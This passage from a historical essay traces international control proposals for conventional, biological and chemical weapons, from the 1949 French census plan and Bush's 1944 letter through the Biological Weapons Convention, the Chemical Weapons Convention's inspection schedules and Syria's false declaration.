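The plan that followed was presented as French, but the United States had done some of the preparatory work. On 9 March 1949 the American delegation gave the British, French and Canadians an informal paper on a census of forces, followed in April by a detailed official one. A memorandum by the American deputy representative, Nash (1949), in *Implementation by the Commission for Conventional Armaments of the General Assembly Resolution*, records a conversation that spring in which British diplomats said they would support the American position on "political and tactical" grounds, although they had security reservations about its scope. They suggested that France introduce a proposal, since the French and Belgians had been behind the Assembly's resolution. The memorandum also describes another option, which was to have a sub-committee draft the plan so that it would not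 be identified with any one country.

France presented a plan on 26 May. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Arms Reduction* (1949), it called for a United Nations census of military forces and conventional arms as the first step towards a general reduction. The plan itself did not limit any country's arms. An international control organ could investigate on the spot to verify what governments reported. The plan would come into force once two-thirds of United Nations members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, had accepted it. The commission approved it on 1 August and sent it to the Council.

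In the Council's debate that October, Chauvel argued that information could be false, incomplete, true or trustworthy, and that only trustworthy information was a useful basis for cooperation. If states began to disarm based on unchecked figures, he argued, dishonest states would gain most. The Soviet plan of February included a control body, but he objected that it did not provide for verifying the figures before the cuts began.

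Malik's own draft, submitted the day before Chauvel spoke, was a single sentence in which the Council would recognise that it was essential for states to submit information on both their conventional forces and atomic weapons. It did not mention verification. Pearson called it disarming, at least in the sense that it was naive. But it exposed a gap in the French census, which left out the atomic weapons that worried the Soviet government most. France answered with a second text, pointing out that the majority's atomic plan already required full information on atomic materials and weapons. That was true, but the Soviet Union had rejected that plan, so in practice it would have had to open its conventional forces to inspection while the American atomic stockpile stayed secret. By then the Soviet Union also had an atomic bomb to declare.

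The Soviet and Ukrainian delegates also objected that the census would serve Western military intelligence. Cadogan called the charge absurd, because every state would submit the same information and accept the same inspections. He also remarked that the Soviet Union was unwilling to reveal what ordinary democracies printed in their daily newspapers. This second point weakens the first, because identical rules would have made a secretive society reveal much more than an open one. The Soviet Union would have given up an advantage without any promise of a smaller American air force in return. Dmitry Manuilsky of Ukraine replied to Cadogan by asking what purpose the figures would serve, other than informing intelligence services, if nobody was going to reduce anything. Western governments could reasonably answer that no agreement on reductions was possible until someone had checked the starting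 figures.

The Council voted on 18 October. Nine members supported the French resolution and two opposed it, but the Soviet Union was one of the two and vetoed it. Malik's sentence received three votes, from the Soviet Union, Ukraine and Egypt, with China against and seven abstentions, as the UN Security Council's *452nd Meeting* (1949) records.

Before the vote, Malik had offered to let the documents go to the General Assembly without a decision, and complained that the other side wanted another veto for the record. His complaint had some merit, because the census could not begin until all five permanent members accepted it, and a vote over Soviet opposition could not bring that closer. The vote could still show the public who was blocking the census, the kind of benefit the State Department had been thinking about in 1947.

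### The merger of 1952

The Soviet delegation walked out of the commission in April 1950 in protest that the Nationalist government still held China's seat. That October President Truman suggested to the General Assembly that it merge the two commissions. His own State Department had advised against a similar step three years earlier. In January 1952 the Assembly replaced the Atomic Energy Commission with a single Disarmament Commission to deal with all armed forces and armaments. The Security Council dissolved the Commission for Conventional Armaments later the same month.

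The methods proposed for controlling atomic and conventional arms remained different after a new body replaced the separate commissions. The Assembly told this body to keep using the majority's atomic plan, which called for international ownership and management, as the basis for discussing atomic energy until someone devised a better or equally effective one. It did not extend that plan to conventional arms. The United States had argued both for separate commissions and for a different kind of control over atomic plants, and only the second position was still in place in 1952.

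### Inspection without ownership

| Question | American safeguards paper, 1947 | Soviet proposals, 1947–1949 | French census plan, 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns or runs the dangerous thing? | States | States | States |
| Does control reach civilian industry? | Left to the treaty, with as little interference as possible | In outline: limits on the military use of civilian factories and transport | No; it counts forces and arms |
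| What may inspectors do? | Enter, move freely and check reports, with special visits in agreed circumstances | Supervise the cuts and the atomic ban, by means not specified | Verify governments' figures on the spot |
| Can a veto block enforcement? | Not the finding of a violation; it can block action by the Security Council, but other states are then released | Yes, since control stays within the framework of the Security Council | There are no limits to enforce, but any permanent member can stop the plan from starting |
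| Are all states bound? | All parties, on equal terms | All states in principle; the cut of one third applies to the five permanent members | All members, once two-thirds accept, including the five |

These schemes are the closest in time to the atomic plans of any for conventional weapons, and they are a test of Zaidi and Dafoe's claim that no other armaments drew such proposals in the 1940s. The claim holds for conventional arms if "such" means proposals for international ownership, which the State Department reserved for atomic energy in 1947. It is doubtful if "such" covers any far-reaching agreement with an international body strong enough to police it. The American paper described a body of that kind, although it was an internal document. The French plan was an official proposal that nine of the Council's eleven members supported, and it would have sent international inspectors to check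 the armed forces of the great powers. But the inspectors would only have counted weapons, because the plan set no limits for them to enforce.

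## Biological weapons: early control ideas and a ban without inspectors

Biological weapons spread disease, or poisons that living things produce, among people, animals or crops. In 1944 American officials were considering how to control them internationally, and from January 1946 the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission had a mandate to propose their elimination. Nobody in those years proposed a plan for them like Baruch's. A 1972 treaty banned the weapons but created no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it.

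### Bush's letter of October 1944

Vannevar Bush wrote to James Conant about the long-term control of biological warfare on 24 October 1944. A month earlier the two men had urged the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, to start work on international control of the atomic bomb, but Stimson was not yet sure, and the bomb was still secret. Biological warfare was easier to discuss. Bush thought large-scale use unlikely in the current war, and public excitement about it had died down. Wellerstein (2012) quotes much of the letter in the blog post *Biological Warfare* and describes the idea as a trial balloon. Bush could discuss regulating one frightening technology fairly openly and later apply the results to the bomb.

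Bush feared that a future aggressor would develop germ weapons in secret and suddenly use them. He proposed full exchange among biologists worldwide. An international organisation would hold frequent conferences on epidemiology in each of the large countries in turn, and a central office would collect public health information, mainly to prevent epidemics. If one country then began a large secret weapons programme, Bush thought there was "a fair chance" that others would find out. He also expected any country without aggressive plans to join in good faith, which implied that a refusal would look suspicious.

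He told Conant that he was "thinking of an entering wedge", though he also wanted to explore the idea on its own merits. The two men followed with a formal memorandum on 27 October.

Wellerstein finds the plan too optimistic, remarking that "an invitation to a conference is not a verification mechanism". A government could run a second, hidden set of laboratories, or send scientists willing to lie to their colleagues. Biological weapons were also an imperfect analogy for the bomb. Doctors everywhere have their own reasons to report epidemics across borders, so Bush's organisation would have been useful even if it never caught a violator. Atomic scientists had no comparable reason to tell foreigners about bomb work.

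### A mandate that nobody used

In January 1946, George Merck, who had directed the American biological programme during the war, warned publicly that nobody planning a lasting peace could safely ignore biological warfare. The Atomic Energy Commission received its mandate the same month, and the American delegation later gave it 195 pages of scientific information, seven of which dealt with biological warfare. Theodor Rosebury, a bacteriologist who had worked in the wartime programme, wrote in *Peace or Pestilence* (1949) that nothing ever came of those seven pages.

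American officials repeatedly discussed who should be responsible for controlling germ weapons. The index to a U.S. Department of State volume of diplomatic papers from 1947 lists thirteen places under "Atomic Energy Commission" that deal with "responsibility for control of" bacteriological weapons. A similar entry for lethal chemical weapons lists five. In September 1947 the United States proposed the definition of weapons of mass destruction that kept both kinds out of the hands of the Commission for Conventional Armaments.

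That settled which body was responsible but not what it should do. When the US State Department argued that month for a separate atomic commission, it relied on the special features of atomic energy and suggested no way of controlling germ weapons.

Poland tried to start talks in the autumn. A New Zealand newspaper report, The Press' *Germ Warfare* (1947), said that Ignace Zlotowski, the Polish delegate on the Atomic Energy Commission, would ask at its next meeting for negotiations on prohibiting germ warfare. Rosebury was unsure whether Zlotowski raised the matter there, but knew no action had followed.

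Trygve Lie, the UN Secretary-General, made the fullest complaint in his annual report of July 1948. He wrote that nobody had ever had a monopoly of bacteriological and chemical weapons, and that some of them were probably as destructive of human life as atomic weapons. Yet member states, he wrote, had made "not a single proposal" for preventing or controlling their manufacture. He suggested that the United Nations begin by studying the problem. Nobody followed up the suggestion, according to *CB Disarmament Negotiations, 1920-1970* (1971), a history of chemical and biological disarmament by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

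Lie's statement is the best contemporary evidence for Zaidi and Dafoe's claim that no other weapons prompted plans like the atomic ones in the 1940s. Gromyko had called in 1946 for a convention against other weapons of mass destruction, and Poland wanted a ban on germ warfare, but neither had proposed a system of control. So for biological weapons the claim holds even on its broadest reading, which a proposal for strong inspection alone would refute.

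### Would control have meant policing medicine?

In the week of Zlotowski's announcement, the American Association of Scientific Workers sent United Nations delegates a confidential memorandum asking them to address bacteriological warfare at once. But according to The Press, the association thought that any civilised country, large or small, rich or poor, could make biological weapons with the ordinary resources of medicine and biology. It also thought that an international policing authority could hardly control them "without interference of the most intimate sort" in work on which people's health depended.

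Rosebury developed this argument in a chapter on international control. He belonged to the association, and some of his phrases closely resemble the memorandum's, so the two are not independent opinions. He considered the American atomic plan a work of technical genius, but compared it to a full-size sailing ship built in the basement of a skyscraper in an inland city, which would surely float if anyone could get it to water. The plan depended on features peculiar to atomic energy. Bombs needed two rare raw materials, a rich industrial country and huge plants that served no other purpose.

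Rosebury found none of these features in biological warfare. The materials were cheap and available everywhere, so an agency could not control them at the source. The facilities hardly differed from those that researchers and industry used in peacetime, so inspectors could not recognise a weapons programme by its buildings. To be effective, they would have to follow the daily work of medicine, public health and industry in every country. Rosebury thought only a world state could do this, and it would have to be far more centralised than any that advocates of world government had suggested. He would not have wanted such a state even if it were possible, because the security would not be worth the lost freedom.

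The American consultants of 1946 had faced the same difficulty in separating peaceful from military work when they considered reactors. They proposed that an international authority own the dangerous plants, so that inspectors would only have to look for plants the authority did not own.

The same solution, international ownership, would have failed for germs. In 1946 an authority could plan to take over the world's atomic industry because most of it had yet to be built. Medical laboratories already existed in every country, and governments could not close them or hand them all to one owner. Without a monopoly, a laboratory's existence would not have been evidence of a violation. Inspectors would have had to judge what its staff intended, the task the consultants had considered hopeless. Rosebury's argument is therefore strong against international ownership, and fairly strong against any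 attempt to find every hidden laboratory.

The objection that inspection would intrude intolerably on medicine is weaker against more modest measures. Health authorities already license and inspect makers of vaccines and medicines, and few people find this intolerable. An international body might have collected reports from the largest laboratories and visited some of them without supervising every doctor. It would have missed small secret projects, but Rosebury did not show that such projects could decide a war. Bush's scheme avoided the intrusion, but it gave nobody the right to inspect.

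Rosebury's second objection was political. He thought the atomic talks had failed partly because governments would still fear a devastating war as long as other mass weapons remained uncontrolled, and partly because the two sides did not trust each other. He expected biological control to face the same distrust, with a weaker technical plan. He concluded that weapons control would have to follow peace instead of creating it, and he proposed no scheme of his own.

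### The official view in 1950 and 1952

American defence advisers reached a similar conclusion about control but drew the opposite lesson from it. The Secretary of Defense had asked a committee under Earl Stevenson, president of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, to review policy on these weapons. One member, Frederick Osborn, had been deputy American representative in the UN atomic talks. On 30 June 1950, five days after the Korean War began, the Committee on Chemical, Biological, and Radiological Warfare (1950) reported that it saw no likelihood of effective international control before "the settlement of the whole problem of armaments".

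The committee also saw no practical use for the term "weapons of mass destruction", the category on which the UN mandate rested. It argued that fire or blockade could also destroy on a vast scale, and it thought nobody had enough data to put most biological weapons in that class. It saw no useful moral distinction between weapons either. It argued that in a total war, an agreement not to use certain weapons would only help whichever side broke it first. Its main recommendations were to drop the American policy of using these weapons only in retaliation and to prepare for both attack and defence.

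The argument made by the Committee on Chemical, Biological, and Radiological Warfare is a reason to distrust promises that nobody can check, but it does not show that checking was impossible. The committee had set out to find gaps in military planning, and it stated its view on control in a single sentence without technical reasons. That sentence is good evidence of what well-informed officials expected in 1950, but much weaker evidence of what inspectors could have done.

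Two years later, amid a bitter dispute, American diplomats were more hopeful in public. North Korea, China and the Soviet Union had accused American forces of using germ weapons in Korea. The United States denied it and asked for an investigation by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which the Soviet delegate dismissed as a biased Swiss organisation. In the new Disarmament Commission, the Soviet delegation wanted to discuss the alleged violations first, but the majority twice voted against this. According to SIPRI, the argument nevertheless led the United States and France to describe how control might work.

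In August 1952 the American delegate conceded that perhaps no safeguard could stop someone from preparing deadly germs in "an apothecary's shop", but he said that a weapon fit for war needed industrial plant and special equipment, which a continuous system of disclosure and verification would probably reveal. Once such a system covered all armed forces and armaments, states could cut production, dismantle plants and destroy stocks in stages. France suggested that governments publish their laboratory research and let others verify it.

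This directly addressed the problem Rosebury had raised by shifting the goal from finding every laboratory to finding programmes large enough to matter. In reply, the Soviet delegate cited a League of Nations committee that had found that supervision of preparations for bacterial warfare could never be complete and would therefore always be ineffectual. Neither side pursued the technical question much further. The American outline also depended on a general disarmament treaty, so it offered little hope of early action.

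### The convention of 1972

Biological weapons were negotiated separately only after 1969. In July of that year, Britain proposed a ban on them alone. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, and warned that a narrower one might intensify the chemical arms race. In November President Nixon declared that the United States would give up all biological warfare, whatever other countries did, and limited the American programme to defensive research. The Soviet side accepted a separate treaty in March 1971, and by August the United States and the Soviet Union had presented identical drafts. The General Assembly commended the text that December by 110 votes to none, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ... Weapons*. The convention opened for signature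 on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975.

The Trench notes that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 did not limit acquiring or stockpiling biological weapons. The parties to the new convention promised never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire them, and to destroy or convert what they had within nine months. They also promised not to help anyone else obtain them and to enforce the ban in their own territory.

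Its first article defines the forbidden material by purpose. It bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes, together with weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. A state may therefore keep dangerous germs for research or for making vaccines. The ban also applies to germs that nobody has yet discovered. But two laboratories could do much the same work and only one be breaking the law, because the rule makes legality depend on motive, which the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had tried hard to avoid.

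No international body is responsible for telling them apart. The parties agree to consult one another about problems. A state that suspects a breach may complain to the UN Security Council, and all parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts, but each permanent member can veto one. The draft arms convention of 1935 was stricter, since a two-thirds majority of its commission could have ordered an inquiry over a great power's objections.

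Another article calls for the fullest possible exchange of equipment and scientific information for peaceful purposes. This is close to what Bush proposed in 1944, but without his central organisation. The drafters presented the exchange as a benefit of membership rather than a way to detect cheating.

### Why governments accepted a ban without inspectors

The American case for treating biological and chemical weapons separately explains much of why the ban had no inspectors. Armies had used gas in modern war, and many states kept stocks to deter an enemy from using it again. The United States argued that these states would not give up their stocks without reliable assurance that others were doing the same. It considered biological weapons a less difficult problem and did not want to delay a ban on them until a dependable chemical ban could be agreed.

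Governments also expected to lose little by giving up biological weapons. Before Nixon's decision, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had sent the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, studies of their high risks and limited military value (Wampler 2001, in *The September 11th Sourcebooks*, a collection of declassified American documents). A government that has decided to give up a weapon even if its rivals keep theirs has less need for inspectors to check that those rivals have disarmed too. By then, the Stevenson committee's argument that unverified agreements help the cheater carried much less weight in Washington, although nobody had refuted it.

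Rosebury's technical difficulty also remained, and researchers were only beginning to study it by experiment. Around 1970, SIPRI arranged visits to biological laboratories in several countries to explore how outsiders might verify that a laboratory was not producing weapons.

Some governments objected to the bargain at the time. France abstained in the General Assembly, partly because it found the international controls inadequate, and banned the weapons under its own law the next year. China called the convention a "sham" and complained that it did not ban chemical weapons.

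### The Soviet programme

Although the Soviet Union was one of the three governments entrusted with the official copies of the treaty, it kept and enlarged a secret weapons programme, much of it inside an organisation that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 an accidental release at Sverdlovsk caused what Wampler calls the deadliest accident in any biological warfare programme of the Cold War. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected the truth, but no inspector had the right to investigate, and the Soviet Union would have vetoed a complaint to the Security Council. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible.

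Soviet officials also had suspicions. Nixon's order allowed American scientists to study offensive uses when developing defences required it, and outsiders could not easily tell where such research stopped. In 1975 a Senate investigation found that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins in defiance of the order. Wampler thinks such revelations were probably one important motive for the Soviet programme. They cannot explain why it began, since the Soviet Union had worked on such weapons long before 1975, and the American stock was tiny by comparison.

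The episode supports Rosebury's view that a government could easily disguise military work as normal science. It counts against Bush's hope that contact among scientists would expose a large secret programme, since much of what Western governments learned about this one came from defectors. But it does not show that inspection would have failed, because nobody had tried it.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

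The parties first tried to repair the convention through voluntary reports on their biological activities, which they agreed to exchange in 1986 and expanded in 1991. A group of government experts examined possible methods of verification in 1992 and 1993. In 1994 a special conference set up a new group, open to all parties, to draft a legally binding addition to the convention. By 2001 the group had a draft protocol under which states would declare relevant facilities and accept visits, and an international organisation could investigate suspected breaches.

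In July of that year the administration of George W. Bush decided not to sign. It doubted that the protocol could verify compliance, and feared that it would put defensive research and companies' confidential information at risk. Many scientists and arms control analysts criticised the decision, and the negotiations collapsed.

Meeting one of the two American objections would have made the other harder to meet. Inspectors with wider powers would have caught more violations but also seen more secrets. A government can consistently hold both objections if it thinks no set of powers would catch enough violations while protecting enough secrets. Rosebury had thought so in 1949, but he was worried about ordinary people's freedom, while the American government of 2001 was worried about its defence laboratories and drug industry. Supporters could reply that the protocol did not have to catch every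 cheat, because even occasional visits would have made a programme on the Soviet scale harder to hide.

The complaints procedure was first used in 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukraine and asked the Security Council to investigate. Only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. That December the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with compliance and verification on its agenda, and hoped it would finish by the end of 2025. By autumn 2025 the group had not agreed on a set of measures. That September President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention using an AI verification system, but he gave few details. The next full review of the convention is due by 2027.

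### From scientific exchange to a treaty

| Question | Bush's letter, 1944 | American outline, 1952 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns or runs the dangerous thing? | States and private laboratories | States, until they dismantle their weapons plants | Nobody may hold the weapons; laboratories stay in national and private hands |
| Does control reach civilian industry? | Only through shared research and health information | Yes, through industrial safeguards to be worked out later | The ban does, but each government enforces it at home |
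| What may inspectors do? | There are none | Verify what states disclose, with the details left open | There are none; the Security Council may start an investigation |
| Can a veto block enforcement? | There is no enforcing body | Left open | Yes, including the investigation itself |
| Are all states bound? | All are invited to take part | All parties to a general disarmament treaty | All parties, on equal terms |

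On the scale of seriousness, Bush's letter ranks as an internal government paper, the American outline as an official proposal, and the convention as a treaty in force. The convention bans a whole class of weapon for great powers and small states alike, which none of the atomic plans of 1946 achieved. But it is not international control in the strict sense, because it gives no international body a standing right to enter a laboratory.

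## Chemical weapons: from a ban on use to inspected factories

Chemical weapons injure or kill by poisoning, usually with a gas or liquid that armies spray or pack into shells. In 1925 governments promised not to use them in war but remained free to make and store them. Experts at the Disarmament Conference concluded in 1932 that international inspectors could not, in practice, supervise the chemical industry. Inspectors now do roughly that under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans the weapons altogether. The convention's organisation in The Hague sends inspectors to civilian plants around the world.

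### A promise not to strike first

After the First World War the victors forbade Germany to make, import or own poison gas, but accepted no such rule themselves. A treaty signed at Washington in 1922 would have banned gas warfare among five great powers. It never came into force, because France disliked its rules on submarines and refused to ratify it.

The League of Nations took up the subject in 1920. Its military advisers reported that limiting the production of gas in peacetime would not restrict its use in war, according to The Trench. René Viviani, a French delegate, argued that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, which would be even harder than preventing the manufacture of guns and ammunition. In 1921 Lord Robert Cecil suggested that scientists publish all their research on war gases, so that no country could count on a secret discovery. Vannevar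 Bush had much the same idea about germ weapons in 1944.

The Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 prohibits the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", and of similar liquids, materials and devices. It also prohibits bacteriological warfare. It has no rules on research, production, storage or training, and it created no body to investigate complaints. It came into force in 1928 and had 146 parties by April 2025.

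The parties agreed to be bound "as between themselves", which made the Protocol a contract. A party could still lawfully use gas against a state that had not joined, or against rebels or a colony. If an enemy used gas first, the victim could reply in kind. By October 1932 twelve states, including France and the Soviet Union, had spelled this out in reservations when they ratified. For them the Protocol amounted to a promise not to use gas first, and they had a reason to keep stocks, since the threat of retaliation was the only penalty for breaking it.

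Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in 1935 tested whether the promise would protect a country that could not retaliate. Both states were parties to the Protocol, and Italy had made no reservation. SIPRI reproduces reports from foreign doctors, one of whom wrote that a British Red Cross unit had treated about 150 people for severe mustard gas burns in three days, many of them women and children. The Italian government never clearly denied using gas, but claimed a right to punish Ethiopian atrocities. The League Council responded with a resolution recalling that both countries were parties to the Protocol. It had imposed economic sanctions for the invasion itself, but they did not stop the war.

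Japan, which had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, also used gas in China. The main powers fighting in Europe in the Second World War had large stocks of gas but did not use them against one another on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation probably restrained them more than the Protocol did, although generals also found gas awkward to use when armies moved fast.

### What the experts concluded in 1932

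At the Disarmament Conference, several governments wanted to ban preparations for gas warfare as well as its use. Italy proposed destroying all stocks, along with any plant that had no peaceful purpose. Denmark suggested an international cartel of chemical firms to make sure none of its members prepared for gas warfare. Turkey went further and proposed that the whole chemical industry "should be internationalized in the same way as the manufacture of war material".

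The Turkish proposal was official and came fourteen years before the Baruch Plan, but it was only a sentence or two long and did not explain who would own the factories or how their existing owners would give them up. The conference did consider the Danish idea. In October 1932 the chairman of its committee on chemical weapons reported that supervision would benefit from agreements between the firms, but that governments had no means of deciding on them.

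Experts from ten countries then examined the practical questions between 17 November and 13 December. They found hardly any equipment used only for gas warfare. Ordinary guns fired gas shells, ordinary aircraft could carry the containers, and the machines for contaminating ground also had peacetime uses. A few substances, such as mustard gas, had no known peaceful use. Governments could ban these, but a country with a chemical industry could quickly make more from ordinary materials. Banning everything that had both peaceful and military uses would either fail or do "irreparable damage" to the industry.

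The British delegate showed that, to be sure nobody was making mustard gas, an inspector would have to follow alcohol through every stage to its final use. Manufacturers could turn alcohol into ethylene, ethylene into chlorhydrin, and chlorhydrin into ethylene glycol, which was used in antifreeze and explosives. They could also turn ethylene glycol into thiodiglycol, and thiodiglycol into mustard gas.

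The experts knew that inspection of this sort could work on a small scale. Some countries taxed alcohol, salt and a few other chemicals, and their officials could enter the factories at any moment. Extending the system to the whole industry would expose every firm's trade secrets, and the experts called international inspection of factories "conceivable in theory, but impossible in practice". They also did not think inspectors could prove a government's intentions. A government that encouraged its industry to make fertiliser also increased its capacity to make explosives, and nobody could show which of the two it wanted.

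The American delegate objected to any foreign inspection, mainly because of trade secrets. The Danish delegate replied that a gas attack was too serious for governments to consider only private interests.

The experts' best argument was that an industrial country could improvise gas warfare. They were less convincing when they treated supervision as hardly worth having unless it covered everything. By their own account, a ban on purely military substances would leave a country with very small quantities of them at the start of a war and delay full production. That delay could matter a great deal in a war against an unprepared neighbour.

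The British draft convention of March 1933 followed most of their advice. It prohibited all preparations for gas warfare, including holding dual-use substances "with intent" to use them as weapons, though the American delegate saw no way to legislate about intent. A permanent commission would examine complaints, and diplomats and experts already in the victim's country could quickly investigate an alleged attack. The draft gave nobody a right to inspect chemical plants, and it let a victim retaliate with gas. SIPRI considers the rules on preparation largely declaratory because nothing in the draft could enforce them. These rules lapsed when the conference failed.

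### The missing plan of the 1940s

No government in the 1940s proposed a system for controlling the manufacture of chemical weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission had a mandate to propose one but never did. In 1948 Trygve Lie complained about the lack of proposals for controlling chemical and germ weapons, and he blamed the long debate about the atomic bomb for distracting attention from both.

In one of the few technical exchanges, in September 1947, Australia wanted to delete "lethal" from before "chemical and biological weapons" in the American definition of weapons of mass destruction. The United States said it had added the word to exclude tear gas and smoke. Nobody discussed how to inspect a chemical plant. Zaidi and Dafoe's claim about the 1940s therefore holds for chemical weapons on its broadest reading, as it does for biological ones.

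### A ban defined by purpose

Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention in Geneva between 1972 and 1992, according to lagen.nu, a Swedish legal site. The talks stalled for years over inspection. In 1984 the United States proposed short-notice inspections that states could not refuse, and the Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987. Iraq's use of gas against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s made a treaty more urgent, and the end of the Cold War made it easier to conclude. The Convention opened for signature in Paris in January 1993 and came into force on 29 April 1997.

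Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention promise never under any circumstances to develop, make, store or use chemical weapons. They cannot attach reservations to its articles, so they have given up the right to retaliate with gas. They may still use tear gas for policing but not as a method of warfare. The United States had drawn much the same line in the 1930s.

The Convention counts every toxic chemical, and every precursor (an ingredient for making one), as a chemical weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Convention, publishes the definition on its website. The Biological Weapons Convention defines germ weapons in a similar way.

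This rule lets a waterworks keep chlorine but treats chlorine in a bomb as a chemical weapon. It also covers poisons not yet invented, which the experts of 1932 had seen that a fixed list could not do. But it again makes intent the test. The reference to types and quantities helps, because inspectors can compare what a plant holds with what its customers buy and ask the owner to explain a large surplus.

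### How inspectors choose what to look at

The Convention adds three lists, called schedules, to this general definition. They determine which chemicals a company must report and which plants inspectors may visit. A chemical on none of the lists is still a weapon if someone intends it as one.

Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have little or no peaceful use and have either a history as weapons or a high potential to become them. A country may have no more than a tonne of them in total, for research, medicine or protection. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in large quantities. Sites must declare Schedule 2 chemicals at a tenth of the level at which inspections begin (UK government, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2025). India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention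 lists the inspection levels, and the treaty text on acts.co.za, *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities related to such Chemicals*, sets the reporting level for Schedule 3.

| Chemicals | Example | A site must declare above (per year) | Inspectors may visit above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Mustard gas, sarin | 100 g for research or medicine | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, part A, with an asterisk | BZ, a drug that causes confusion | 1 kg | 10 kg |
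| Schedule 2, rest of part A | Amiton, a former pesticide | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

Thiodiglycol was the last step before mustard gas in the British delegate's example of 1932. The Convention lets inspectors ignore the alcohol, ethylene and antifreeze and focus on the few sites that handle large amounts of thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in inks and dyes. The threshold for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine is lower because these elements occur in nerve agents and mustard gas, and a plant using them could more easily switch to weapons.

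Routine inspections start from the figures companies report, which each government collects every year and sends to the OPCW. The OPCW then chooses the plants to visit. Schedule 2 plants get at least 48 hours' notice and Schedule 3 plants at least 120. According to a UK government guide for companies (2016), the inspectors mainly check that the declaration is accurate and that the plant's activities are consistent with the treaty. They tour the site, examine records and may take samples. An annex on confidentiality protects trade secrets, the main worry in 1932. Before the Covid-19 pandemic the OPCW inspected about 240 industrial sites a year out of several thousand, so most plants rarely saw an inspector.

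The Convention got round the 1932 verdict partly by setting a more modest goal. It does not track every tonne of every chemical, and a company can make small amounts of many Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals without reporting them. The designers accepted this because armies need chemical weapons by the tonne. The designers also needed a way to look for undeclared plants.

### Challenge inspections, which nobody has requested

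Any party that suspects another of cheating may demand an inspection of any place on the other's territory, declared or not. The accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-state Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within twelve hours because they find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

The inspected state gets at least twelve hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It must let the team into the suspected site within 108 hours of that arrival, and the inspectors can check vehicles leaving the site while they wait. Under "managed access", the state may then cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and negotiate over which rooms the team enters. According to the treaty text from the OPCW, the Council afterwards considers whether the state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right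 to request an inspection. An accuser that abused this right may have to pay some of the cost.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. One reason is that an accuser would probably have to reveal some of its intelligence. If the inspectors then found nothing, the suspect would look innocent and could demand an inspection in return. Supporters of the procedure say that it may deter cheating even if nobody uses it. The lack of requests doesn't disprove this, because successful deterrence leaves no trace. But governments have had strong suspicions in several cases and still not requested an inspection, so a potential cheat could conclude that they are unlikely to do so.

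### Powers, members and destroyed stocks

No member of the OPCW has a veto. The Council and the annual Conference of the States Parties try to reach consensus but can decide important matters by a two-thirds majority. If a state ignores a request to correct a violation, the Conference may suspend that state's rights. It may also recommend joint measures to the other members and, in particularly grave cases, must refer the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Only the Security Council, where the veto applies, can impose binding sanctions or authorise force.

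The OPCW's staff also have less freedom to act than the treaty's detailed procedures suggest. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) reminded governments that the staff cannot start an investigation unless a state asks for one. If a member requests help after a chemical attack, the Director-General must open an investigation within 24 hours and normally finish it within another 72. The experts of 1932 had wanted similarly fast investigations, because the traces of some gases disappear within hours.

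By 2023 the Convention had 193 parties. Israel had signed but not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had done neither. Eight members had declared stocks of chemical weapons, 72,304 tonnes of agent in all, most of it Russian or American. The United States destroyed its last declared munition in July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline. OPCW inspectors had by then verified the destruction of all declared stocks, the first time an international body had done so for a whole class of weapons of mass destruction.

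### Syria's false declaration

The total of 72,304 tonnes includes only what states declared. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes, and foreign ships took away the most dangerous part for destruction. The OPCW (2026) has since consistently reported that the declaration was neither accurate nor complete, and has documented many chemical attacks in the country.

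A joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW named those responsible for attacks until 2017, when Russia used its veto in the Security Council to end the team's mandate. In response, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 in 2018 to give their own organisation the task. Its investigators then blamed the Syrian air force for attacks at Al-Lataminah in 2017. The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria ninety days to declare the facilities and weapons behind these attacks, disclose any chemical weapons it still had and correct its original declaration. According to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, the government did none of this. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office, the first time it had punished a member in this way.

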